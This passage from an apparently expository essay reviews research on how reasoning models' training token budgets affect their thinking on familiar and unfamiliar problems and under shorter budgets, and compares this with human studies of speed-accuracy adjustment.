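This is strong evidence that extra thinking can remain useful at many times the training budget. It is less informative about the other two questions, because the person running the model sets the number of rounds, and the model neither asks for another round nor decides that it has done enough.

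### Familiar and unfamiliar problems

An agent's training budget can affect how it thinks even when the test budget stays the same. In *Beyond What Seems Necessary*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve polynomial equations, with caps from 128 to 4,096 tokens. They tested it on new polynomial equations and on an unfamiliar topic, expressions that mix several arithmetic operations. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of ten attempts was right.

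On the familiar equations, accuracy peaked with a cap of 256 tokens and then fell slightly. On the unfamiliar topic, it kept rising up to a cap of 4,096, so a designer who looked only at familiar problems would have set the cap too low for the unfamiliar ones.

In that comparison, the models trained with larger caps also had more tokens during the test, so Xue and colleagues ran it again and allowed every model 4,096 tokens. The pattern was the same. The models trained with small caps could now write at length, but this did not make up for what they had learned under those caps.

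With caps of 128 or 256 tokens, the model got almost no reward for a long time. Its answers then suddenly became shorter, its reward began to rise, and it eventually learned to answer with little written working. With a cap of 4,096, its answers grew longer throughout training. This suggests that the small caps led the model to learn a way of solving these particular equations that was less useful elsewhere.

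The researchers also offer a mathematical reason why repeated steps might lead to a more general solution. A small case of their theorem involves three positions, 0, 1 and 2. The correct rule moves 0 to 1, 1 to 2, and 2 back to 0, but the training data show only what happens to 0 and 1. A learner that applies its rule once can fit the data and still send 2 anywhere. If it must instead apply the same rule four times to produce each answer, any rule that gives the right results for 0 and 1 must also send 2 to 0, which is correct.

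More repetition doesn't always help in this example. With five applications, a rule that sends 2 to 1 can still fit the data. The theorem shows that repetition can rule out wrong solutions for many step counts, but not all.

Xue and colleagues found a similar pattern in networks that pass their input through the same layers repeatedly. On a puzzle that involves jumping back through a sequence of symbols, accuracy on familiar cases was close to 100% with two passes, while accuracy on cases held out of training kept improving up to about 44 passes. They don't claim that this always happens, since a misleading shortcut may survive any number of passes.

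### Moving to a shorter budget

An agent that doesn't adjust its thinking time to a new budget misses an improvement if the budget is larger, and may never answer if it is smaller. For example, the Frogger agent trained in a game that waited for each move, and in real time it was still thinking when the cars arrived.

In Setlur and colleagues' comparison, the models trained with caps of 8,000 and 16,000 tokens did worse when limited to 4,000 tokens than the model trained with that limit. Training with a large budget therefore doesn't necessarily prepare a model for a small one, even if it teaches better methods.

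Saving partial work makes a cut-off less harmful. When Wu and colleagues shortened each round of reasoning from 16,000 tokens to 8,000 in tests of the original model, about 20% of rounds ended unfinished. Accuracy for a given total budget hardly changed, because the model could continue from its summary. With rounds of 4,000 tokens, nearly half ended unfinished and accuracy fell substantially, because the summaries contained too little progress to build on and the model tended to start from scratch.

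Training can also make a model use fewer tokens without a fixed penalty on length. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Advantage Estimation for Reinforcement Learning in Large Reasoning Models*, divided the answers to each question into a longer half and a shorter half and compared their rewards to see which length did better on that question. They could then favour shorter answers by giving the longer half slightly less weight. They report a 2.63-fold improvement on mathematics problems with low token budgets, and 45.5% fewer tokens for the same performance.

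Such a model will be better prepared for a tight limit that it isn't told about. A model that can read its budget can also choose a quick method when time is short and a thorough one when it isn't.

### People whose time pressure changes

People can change their pace quickly when told to. In *Speed or Accuracy Instructions During Skill Learning*, Vékony, Marossy and colleagues (2020) asked 61 students to press whichever of four keys matched the position of a picture on a screen. Some positions followed a hidden pattern. During training, one group had to respond as quickly as possible and the other as accurately as possible. After a ten-minute rest, the researchers told both groups to be fast and accurate.

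After the switch, the groups no longer differed statistically significantly in speed, although a small difference in accuracy remained. Both groups had learned the hidden pattern about equally well. The accuracy group had made so few errors in training that its knowledge of the pattern didn't show in its error rate until the instructions changed. This is a good reason to test an agent under more than one time pressure to find out what it has learned. But the task involved quick reactions to a visible target, so the result is weak evidence about longer deliberation.

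People also adjust when they have to work out the time pressure themselves. *Overcoming Indecision by Changing the Decision Boundary* reports that people changed how much evidence they required depending on task difficulty and reward timing. Rats likewise took longer to decide when the wait after an error increased.

In Kira and colleagues' experiment with hidden deadlines, participants responded faster immediately after a cancelled trial and slowed gradually over runs of trials without a cancellation. Yet after the deadlines ended, they did not fully return to their old thresholds.

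The participants had plenty of opportunity to notice the change. The final phase lasted ten sessions of roughly 230 trials each. If deadlines had been cancelling 3% of trials, a run of 99 trials without a cancellation would happen by chance only about one time in twenty. Kira and colleagues speculate that the participants still believed, perhaps unconsciously, that taking longer could be penalised, or that they allowed for the chance of another change. Their extra practice may also have contributed, and the experiment had no comparison group that practised for as long without deadlines.
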